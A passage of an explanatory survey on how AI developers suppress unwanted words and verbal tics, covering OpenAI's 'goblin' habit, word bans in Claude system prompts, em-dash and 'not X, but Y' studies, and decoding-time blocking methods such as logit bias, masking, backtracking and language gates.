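OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear signs to November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. For a rare word, a rise of 175% multiplies the odds by about 2.75, a shift of only about 1 in log-odds. The weaker of the two invented bans on *naanu*, which lowered its score by 2, would more than cancel a shift of that size.

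GPT-5.4 brought a larger rise. This time OpenAI traced much of it to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. The personality was a system prompt that asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was therefore about 78 times as common with the Nerdy prompt as without it:

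(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the stage of training that adjusts a model towards outputs with higher scores. One of the scores rewarded a Nerdy style. The company compared outputs for the same task and found that this score favoured those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit spread. As creature words became more common with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI suggests that later training then reinforced them, because developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 did contain many goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

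OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so those changes came too late for it. When employees noticed goblins while testing the model in Codex, the company added a rule to the prompt.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reproduces the rule, which appears twice in the prompt. The rule forbids talking about the six creatures, or other animals and creatures, "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Repeating an instruction can improve compliance in some settings, but OpenAI has not explained why it repeated this one.

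OpenAI also does not report how well the rule worked. It did publish a command that starts Codex without the rule by deleting every line of the instructions that contains "goblins", so anyone could run the same tasks with and without the rule and count how often the creatures are mentioned. Rare words need large samples, however. In a hypothetical case where the rule cut the share of replies mentioning a goblin from 1% to 0.5%, a reliable test would need about 4,700 replies with the rule and as many without it.

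### Claude's "genuinely" and "honestly"

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so readers can track a word ban from one model to the next. Willison (2026) reported in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the 4.6 prompt included an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and that the 4.7 prompt did not.

The ban returned within six weeks in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a Russian page for a prompt written in English, with "actually" in place of "straightforward". Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), for a more capable model released twelve days later, has no such ban. The original three words returned in July, now with a reason, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the same sentences appear in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable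 5.1* (2026). The stated reason is that Claude is honest by default and can make its point directly, whereas these modifiers sound disingenuous.

| Prompt | Date in 2026 | Banned words | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | No |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | None of these | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | genuinely, honestly, actually | No |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | None of these | – |
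| Opus 5 | 24 July | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | genuinely, honestly, straightforward | Yes |
| Opus 5, revised | 30 October and 9 November | The same three, with several stock phrases and devices | Yes |

In the revised Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic asks for plain writing and forbids asides between em dashes, "not X, but Y" framing, colons that set up a reveal, and phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat". Anthropic also revised the prompt for the older Opus 4.7 on 9 November, but added neither the three words nor the new list (Anthropic, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7*, 2026).

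The prompts show what changed but not why. Willison wrote that Anthropic dropped the ban from Opus 4.7 "presumably" because the new model no longer had the habit. This guess is reasonable and fits with Anthropic leaving the words out again in November, but he gave no counts to support it. *Evolution of Claude System Prompts* interprets the ban as a deliberate choice of persona for Claude Sonnet, a smaller model, on the grounds that only Sonnet had it. This explanation looks weak because the Opus 4.6 prompt had the same ban.

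In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) offered two explanations for the return. Either the overuse of "honestly" was hard to train out, or someone reported it too late. The first seems more likely because Anthropic had been banning the word in other models since February.

The absence of a ban from a published prompt also doesn't prove that the model has no such ban, because the model receives instructions beyond the published text. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending a conversation that do not appear in its published prompt. The model's responses attributed these rules to blocks of instructions for particular features.

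"Genuinely" and "honestly" should be easier to ban than *naanu*. A Tulu sentence that needs "I" must have some word for it, but most sentences with "honestly" still work without it. In the newer prompts, the reason given for the ban includes an instruction for Claude to state its point directly, which suggests leaving the word out. "Straightforward" is different, because it is sometimes the right adjective.

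The prompts also use some of the words and punctuation they forbid. The Fable 5.1 prompt includes an instruction to acknowledge a person's bad experience "proportionately and genuinely", and the revised Opus 5 prompt has asides between em dashes. Models tend to copy patterns from their context, so these passages could weaken the bans. Comparing each prompt's outputs with those from a version without the forbidden words and punctuation would show whether they do.

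### Em dashes under an explicit ban

The em dash is a long dash used to set off part of a sentence, and many readers treat it as a sign of machine-written text. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) measured how well instructions suppress it. Twelve models from five companies wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, once with no restriction and once with an instruction to write prose without headings, bullet points, bold text or other Markdown formatting. Most models wrote ten essays under each condition.

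The instruction removed almost all the formatting from every model's essays. Its effect on em dashes, which it didn't mention, varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 9.09 to 0.19 per 1,000 words, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 10.62 to 9.10. Two Llama models used none with or without the instruction.

Freeburg then tested four models in a third condition, which added "Do not use em dashes" to the formatting instruction. The table shows em dashes per 1,000 words.

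| Model | No restriction | No Markdown | No Markdown and no em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |

Banning the dash by name roughly halved its frequency in GPT-4.1 and cut it by two-thirds in DeepSeek V3, compared with the formatting instruction alone, but neither model stopped using it. Even at DeepSeek's rate, about 79% of 1,000-word essays would contain at least one dash if dashes were distributed at random. In 5,000-word essays, GPT-4.1 used 6.97 dashes per 1,000 words despite the ban, while Claude Opus 4.6 used none.

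Devadiga and Chopra left open whether a ban on listed Kannada words also affects unlisted ones. The result for Claude bears on this question. Here a general request for plain prose removed 98% of the uses of an unlisted mark in one model and almost none in another, so the effect may depend as much on the model as on the wording.

Freeburg explains models' em dash habit as a remnant of Markdown. In this account, models learn from text in which dashes mark boundaries, and when an instruction forbids headings and bullets, they keep using the em dash because it is also ordinary punctuation. Later training strengthens or weakens the habit. The evidence for the first step is weak. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the tuned version produced none. The theory also doesn't explain why the instruction suppressed em dashes in Claude but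 not in GPT-4.1.

The differences between companies are better evidence that later training affects em dash use, since all of the companies presumably trained on broadly similar web text. Even so, a high rate is not always excessive. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, with a range of 0.33 to 17.12, so GPT-4.1 used em dashes about as often as the average essayist in the sample, even when told not to use them.

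These rates date from February and March 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each released several newer models since. The rates are also imprecise: under the same condition, GPT-5.4 produced 1.43 per 1,000 words in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. Anthropic put em-dash asides on the Opus 5 list in October, which suggests that the habit had persisted but doesn't show how common it was.

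### "Not X, but Y"

Both companies also forbid certain contrastive phrasing. The Codex prompt has a rule against platitudes such as "I will do X, not Y" next to one of its goblin bans, and the revised Opus 5 prompt forbids "not X, but Y" framing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), which examines such contrasts in research papers, cites an industry study that compared 90,000 articles by nine models with 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT. In that study, GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing, a broad category that includes "rather than" and "does not", about 12 times as often as the human writers.

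Frequency alone doesn't show whether a model uses the "not X, but Y" pattern badly. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined the Mandarin version, *bushi X, ershi Y*, in 5,285 answers by five commercial models. The models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as a collection of human texts, though those texts answered different prompts. The researchers then checked whether the context of each use gave a reason to consider X and whether rejecting X added anything. For example, "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success, but the contrast is unnecessary if nobody has mentioned the CPU.

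| Use of the pattern | Models (307 uses) | Humans (33 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Correct but unneeded | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the models' answers and the researchers then audited the labels. The human sample is small. If the shares held for every model, though, unneeded corrections would be about 4 to 15 times as dense in the models' answers as in the human texts, and needed ones about 2 to 7 times as dense.

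Nearly half of the models' uses of the pattern corrected something that needed correcting, and a model that obeyed a strict ban would have to rephrase those too. The goblin rule has an exception for relevant creatures, but a similar exception for relevant corrections would depend on the model to judge relevance, which it already does poorly.

Peng and colleagues also traced the habit to a likely source that resembles the goblin reward. They tested five reward models, programs that score answers during training, on the original answers and on versions reordered to "Y, not X". Where the correction was unneeded, three of the five scored the original order higher in 68% to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This held even when another model had rated the two versions equal in general quality. The fourth leaned toward the original less strongly, and the fifth leaned toward the reordered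 version.

Two large models acting as judges also failed to separate good uses of the pattern from bad ones. When the context gave no reason for the correction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred the original to a version that kept only Y, with an average score of 0.63, where 0.5 is a tie. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.52. Neither judge's preference was measurably stronger when the correction was needed. In open models, training on sample answers and training on preferences both tended to make the pattern more frequent. A developer who used such judges to choose training data would therefore risk reinforcing a pattern that the developer's own prompt forbids.

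### What a prompt rule can do before the next model

The main advantage of a prompt rule is speed. Anthropic revised the Opus 5 prompt on 30 October and again ten days later, whereas OpenAI's fixes to its training data could not help a model already in training. But a rule only works where the prompt is used. The goblin rule covers Codex, and the published Claude prompts cover Anthropic's website and mobile apps. Developers who build on the same models with their own prompts have to write their own bans.

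The effect of a ban depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes in its essays without a ban, but an explicit ban removed them all. In GPT-4.1, a third remained. GPT-5.4 used fewer with no instruction (0.75 per 1,000 words) than GPT-4.1 did when told not to use any (3.86). OpenAI had evidently changed something between the two models that reduced em dashes more than the ban did, though Freeburg can only infer that the change targeted them.

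Removing an instruction can also reduce unwanted words. The Nerdy personality was a prompt, and OpenAI credits its retirement with the drop in creature words in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If its former users had then seen the word "goblin" as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%, but OpenAI doesn't give the actual figure. A prompt author might first check whether another instruction, such as a request to be playful, is making an unwanted word more likely.

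Anthropic seems to be relying less on prohibitions in some prompts and more in others. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, about the company's programming tool, quotes Tariq Shihipar, a member of its technical staff, as saying that the company now tries to steer its Fable models through context instead of rules like "do not do this". But the list of forbidden expressions grew in the Opus 5 prompt for Anthropic's general apps.

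### Habits that may replace the banned one

A model may replace a banned word with one that is just as unwelcome. OpenAI's rule guards against this by covering all other creatures as well as the six it names. The evidence that banned habits return in another form is suggestive at best.

Breunig thinks Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames a system prompt that discouraged bullets without explanation. The Fable 5 prompt discouraged them, but the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July allowed them wherever they helped with clarity. If Opus 5 also wrote this way in the Claude apps, discouraging bullets can't have been the whole cause.

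Anthropic banned "honestly" in the Opus 5 prompt in July and added "honest caveat" in October. The October revision also banned em-dash asides and colons that set up a reveal, which can serve a similar purpose. The model may have switched from a banned expression to a similar one, or it may have overused all of them from the start, with Anthropic noticing them at different times. Counting each expression before and after each change would show which explanation is right.

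Freeburg's em-dash experiment counted only the em-dash character and checked for double hyphens and shorter dashes as substitutes only in the Llama essays. A model that replaced em-dashes with hyphens would have scored zero. A fuller test would look for any punctuation mark or common phrase that became more frequent under the ban.

If a prompt supplies a replacement, the model may repeat it too readily. The Fable 5.1 prompt forbids drawing well-known characters and includes a sample reply that offers a skateboarding axolotl instead of Sonic the Hedgehog. When Willison sent the request from that example, the model offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. He had copied the request exactly, so this doesn't show that the model would offer axolotls in response to other requests, though he wondered whether it might.

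## Asking the model compared with blocking the word

Banning a word in a prompt works only to the extent that the model follows the instruction. Anyone who controls decoding can instead block the word with software, even when the model assigns it a high probability. But the software has to recognise every form of the word, and the model still has to generate something else in its place.

### Three ways to block *naanu*

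The simplest tool is logit bias, a number that software adds to a token's logit before sampling. OpenAI's API reference allows values from −100 to 100. In the earlier invented example, a bias of −100 lowers the logit of *naanu* from 5 to −95, so its probability starts with more than 40 zeros after the decimal point. Hard masking sets the logit to minus infinity, which makes the probability exactly zero.

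Both methods act on tokens, not words. OpenAI's guide to logit bias warns that a blocked word can still appear with different capitalization or as a different sequence of tokens. To block *naanu*, a developer has to find the tokens for "naanu" and "Naanu", each with and without a leading space.

A word without a token of its own is harder to block. Suppose the tokenizer splits *naanu* into "na" and "anu". Blocking "na" stops *naanu*, but it also stops every other word that starts with that token, perhaps including the greeting *namaskāra*. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the English example of "catatonic". If a tokenizer splits it into "cat" and "atonic", blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token. Software can instead block "anu" only when it follows "na". That spares *namaskāra*, but the model has already written "na" and may finish it as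 a misspelling.

Backtracking avoids this problem. The software lets the model finish the word, then compares it with the list. If the word is *naanu*, the software deletes the text back to the word's first token, blocks that token at that position only, and has the model choose again, so *namaskāra* remains available everywhere else. This is slower because the model has to write the deleted part again.

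None of these methods catches a form that the list doesn't cover, such as *nanna*, the Kannada for "my". *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (Jon, Variš and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem in English-to-Czech translation, because most Czech words take many endings. The translation models often produced another form of the banned word instead. Training the models on word stems reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

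In one test from the same study, the researchers banned all the content words of a model's first translation, to force a paraphrase. In another, they banned only the words that a human translation didn't contain. With the strictest whole-word filter, the BLEU score fell from 46.5 to 8.7 in the first test and rose to 49.4 in the second. The second result overstates the benefit, since BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and another quality measure, COMET, fell slightly. Still, the difference between the tests is large enough to suggest that blocking a word does little harm when a better one exists, but a lot when the word was already a good choice.

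### The Italian Taboo study

The most direct comparison of asking and blocking is *Don't Say It!*, the study of models playing Taboo. The researchers copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game, and the models had to describe each card's target word in at most 30 words. The prompt banned the card's forbidden words and any word with the same root. A description counted as clean if it contained neither the target word nor any forbidden word or related form.

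The researchers tried two ways of blocking words. Before the model started writing, masking ruled out every token that overlapped with the stem of a forbidden word. Backtracking checked each finished word against the stems.

They also tried steering Gemma 3 4B's internal features using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's hidden state into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. For each forbidden word, they found the feature that responded most strongly to it. While the model wrote, they pushed its hidden state away from the average direction of these features. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

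| Method | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-OSS-20B, no reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Masking | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |
| Steering | 55.7% | – | – |

Asking Gemma to avoid the words produced most of the improvement, and masking fixed another 14 of the 194 descriptions. Steering did much worse than asking. With reasoning on, GPT-OSS-20B did better when asked to avoid the words than when they were blocked.

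Masking did remove all the forbidden words, but almost all the failures under masking and backtracking came from descriptions that contained the target, which the researchers had neither blocked nor explicitly forbidden. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B included the target in 12.9% of descriptions with no ban, 3.1% with a ban in the prompt and 17.5% with either masking or backtracking. One possible reason is that a list of forbidden words in the prompt makes the task look like a guessing game, in which naming the answer is obviously wrong, while masking and backtracking give the model no such hint.

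The prompt banned both the listed words and their related forms, but it was better at stopping the listed words. Without a ban, 52.1% of Gemma's descriptions contained a listed word and another 12.3% contained only a related form. With the ban, these figures fell to 2.6% and 4.6%, so related forms went from about a fifth of the violations to nearly two-thirds. GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning still used a listed word in 16.0% of descriptions and only a related form in 8.7%. With reasoning, the figures were 1.0% (two cards) and 0.5% (one card).

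People make these mistakes as well. When human players described a word spontaneously, 82.1% of their descriptions avoided all forbidden words and related forms. When they had time to think, 97.5% did.

Masking by stem also blocked many harmless words. The target word on one card is *accipicchia*, an exclamation of surprise, and the phrase *per la miseria* is forbidden. The software treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. On average, it blocked 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of 262,145.

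### Whether anyone could guess the word

A description that avoids the prohibited words is still useless if nobody can guess the target from it. The researchers had both models act as guessers and checked whether the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely tokens. They also showed descriptions to human players.

| Method | Gemma's descriptions, Gemma guessing | Gemma's descriptions, GPT-OSS-20B guessing | Human guessers, all models' descriptions |
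|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 24.7% | 9.3% | – |
| Ban in the prompt | 11.3% | 3.6% | 23.4% |
| Masking | 17.5% | 7.7% | 38.1% (both blocks) |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% | |
| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% | 31.0% |

All three sets of guessers did better with blocked descriptions than with prompted ones. According to the paper, this is because blocking a word pushes the model towards less obvious but more precise wording, while telling it to avoid the word makes it overcautious and vague.

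The human results are weaker evidence than they look. The percentages match 15 correct guesses out of 64 for prompting, 24 out of 63 for blocking and 9 out of 29 for steering. With so few guesses, the difference between prompting and blocking is not quite statistically significant at the usual threshold. Some of the blocked descriptions were also by GPT-OSS-20B, and these often contained the answer. If the researchers left those in, blocking looked more informative than it was. Gemma rarely gave away the answer, so its results are more convincing.

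The descriptions were poor by human standards in any case. People guessed the target from other people's spontaneous descriptions 95% of the time.

Blocking and steering also made the model switch languages. The prompted descriptions stayed in Italian, but 6.3% of the blocked ones and 44.8% of the steered ones switched, mostly to English, French or Spanish. Evidently, keeping the model from using an Italian word can also make it stop writing in Italian. A Tulu system that steered away from Kannada words would need a check for the same problem.

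### Soft bans and retraining

Most writers don't want to ban a cliché in every context. "Tapestry" is overused in fiction by language models, but an essay on weaving needs it. Paech and colleagues built a backtracking tool with an adjustable ban strength *s*, from 0 to 1. When the model writes a listed word or phrase, the software returns to its first token and lowers that token's probability:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

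In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and *s* is 0.2. "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, and the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. The formula divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, which gives 0.0099. The software then discards every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. "Mural" has only about a twentieth, so "Tapestry" is the only candidate left. If there had been a good alternative, the same penalty would have removed "Tapestry".

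Unlike a ban in a prompt, a soft ban lowers the token's logit by a fixed amount, so the writer knows the size of the penalty in advance. The reduction is 4.6 at a strength of 0.2 and 23 at full strength.

Paech and colleagues tested the tool on Gemma 3 12B with lists of up to 8,000 overused words and phrases. It removed all of them without lowering the quality of the writing, as graded by GPT-5. Simply blocking the tokens for 8,000 entries lowered the quality score from about 68 out of 100 to 28 and made the text repetitive and incoherent. Backtracking can also catch patterns that have no fixed wording. The tool used a search pattern to eliminate "It's not X, it's Y" from the output of a small Qwen model.

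The main drawback is slower text generation. A list of 1,000 entries cut the rate by 69%, and one of 8,000 cut it by 96%. Few people need lists that long, but the slowdown led the researchers to train the bans into the model.

Their training method uses the points where the tool had to backtrack. Gemma used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers, so a training example might stop after "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" as the rejected token and "Nadia" and "Freya" among the preferred ones. Training raises the preferred tokens' scores until they lead by a set margin, and keeps the scores of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values. The retrained Gemma used 83% to 92% fewer of the listed expressions, with almost no change in writing quality. DPO, a standard method of training on preferences, removed 81% to 82% and lowered the quality score by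 5 to 13 points. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new method removed only 66%.

### Blocking a whole language

A list can't include every word of an unwanted language, so some methods block or favour tokens by script. The Language Confusion Gate, by Zhang and colleagues, is a small network that takes the model's hidden state as input before each token. It predicts which of four groups the next token may come from: Chinese and Japanese, Latin letters, symbols, or everything else. The software then masks the other groups. To train the gate, the researchers divided each of the model's logits by the length of the token's stored vector and used the tokens that then ranked as most likely. The division removed the advantage that long vectors give to dominant languages.

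With the gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share containing stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%. A prompt that explained language confusion and gave one Korean example lowered the share with Chinese or Japanese characters only to 4.2%. This was a weak form of asking, because the prompt named only one word to avoid, the one in its example. The gate also suppressed some legitimate mixing. Where Latin letters could be correct, Qwen3-8B used them more often than human translators did before the gate was added. With the gate, it used them in 25.9% of translations, less often than the human translators.

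Token boosting, the opposite approach, raises the logits of every token in the requested script. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, added 5 to these logits in Llama 3 8B and had the model summarise news articles. The table shows the share of summaries in the wrong language.

| Language | No language specified | Language named in the prompt | Token boosting |
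|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 99.4% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Arabic | 98.3% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Chinese | 98.9% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Korean | 99.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% |
| French | 40.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Naming the language was enough in most cases, and boosting removed most of the remaining failures. The basic method didn't slow the model down, but an adaptive version, which acts only when the choice of language is uncertain, reduced the speed by about 27%. A boost that is too strong makes the model spell English abbreviations in Thai letters. Boosting can also harm a model that already answers in the right language. Ukarapol and colleagues report no loss of quality on one such model, Qwen3-4B, but their table shows its Hindi score falling from 21.8 to 16.6.

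The third method, *TLPO*, changes the model's weights. Training finds the first token in the wrong language, takes the 16 most likely candidates at that point, and rewards those that keep the text in the right language. Across four models and four languages, the share of clean responses rose from 96.7% to 99.2% when English words didn't count as errors. Average accuracy on other tasks barely changed, from 58.4% to 58.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning on sample answers made the responses just as clean but lowered accuracy to 50.7%. When English words did count as errors, TLPO raised the clean share from 63.3% to 77.6% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

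TLPO also made wrong-language tokens less likely when they weren't among the 16 candidates and so weren't targeted in training. It did this by changing the model's weights, which a prompt can't do.

None of these methods would help much with Tulu as they stand. The gate never masks the group that contains Kannada script. If the Tulu is in Latin letters, boosting adds the same amount to *naanu* and *yān*, so a 20 to 1 ratio between them doesn't change. TLPO could in principle learn the difference, but it would need software that can tell a Kannada word from a Tulu one.

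### What the Tulu study blocked

Devadiga and Chopra compared their prompt with three kinds of software control on Llama 3.1 70B, and the prompt appeared to win.

| Method on Llama 3.1 70B | Contaminated replies | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Request for Tulu only | 82% | 15% |
| Full prompt without the list | 21% | 70% |
| Logit bias | 18% | 72% |
| NeuroLogic | 15% | 68% |
| Hard constraints | 12% | 75% |
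| Full prompt | 6% | 78% |

These results can't come from a complete block, because software that blocked all 50 watchlist words in every spelling would score 0%. NeuroLogic is a search method that compares several possible continuations. Devadiga and Chopra describe it as guaranteeing that chosen phrases stay out, but 15% of its replies contained a watchlist word.

The study doesn't specify which words the software blocked. The software may have blocked only some of the watchlist, such as the 15 pairs in the sample prompt. It may also have missed capitalised words or words that Llama's tokenizer splits in more than one way. The logit bias could also have been too weak.

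It is also unclear what prompt the software controls ran with. It must have included a good deal of Tulu grammar, because accuracy was 68% to 75%, against 15% with the bare request, and blocking words can't teach a model grammar. If it was the full prompt without the list, hard constraints lowered contamination from 21% to 12%, while the list lowered it to 6%. In that case, the list beat an incomplete block by six replies in 100.

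Devadiga and Chopra's better argument for prompting is that most commercial services accept only text. Many users can therefore only ask the model to avoid a word. Even where logit bias exists, it may not work with every model. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation listed it as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models.

A fair test would use backtracking on all 50 words, with and without the list in the prompt. Every reply would then pass the watchlist, so native speakers would rate the replies instead.

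### What takes the blocked word's place

When a word is blocked, the model's existing preferences determine what replaces it. In the earlier example with three candidates, masking *naanu* gives English "I" a probability of 88% and Tulu *yān* 12%. The invented instruction to write *yān* instead of *naanu* doesn't rule out *naanu* completely, as the mask does, but it gives *yān* a probability of 88%, about seven times as high as under the mask.

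Real models behave similarly. In an example from an earlier version of OpenAI's guide, "time" was blocked after "Once upon a", and the model continued with "midnight dreary", from the opening of Poe's "The Raven". In a recipe, blocking "pot" might produce "saucepan", which is what the user wanted. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* describes a worse case, in which lowering the scores of tokens for "Paris" led GPT-3 to answer a question about the capital of France with "France is a country". In the Taboo study, Gemma under a block wrote a fluent sentence that obeyed the rules but wrongly described *semolino* ("semolina") as a small drop of often salty liquid, like a tear.

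Logit bias can also favour a word, but it raises the word's probability at every position, even where the sentence doesn't need it. In OpenAI's earlier guide, a bias of 10 made "microwave" appear too often in recipes. A boost for *yān* could likewise make "I" appear too often in the reply. A prompt is better suited to supplying a word, because the model can use it where the meaning calls for it.

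The two approaches could work together, with the prompt supplying *yān* and backtracking catching any *naanu* that remains. For fixed pairs, a developer could skip the backtracking and replace the word after the model has finished. That would work for "I" as long as the verb already has its Tulu ending, but not for "you", because the software would have to know whether the speaker is addressing a child or a stranger.
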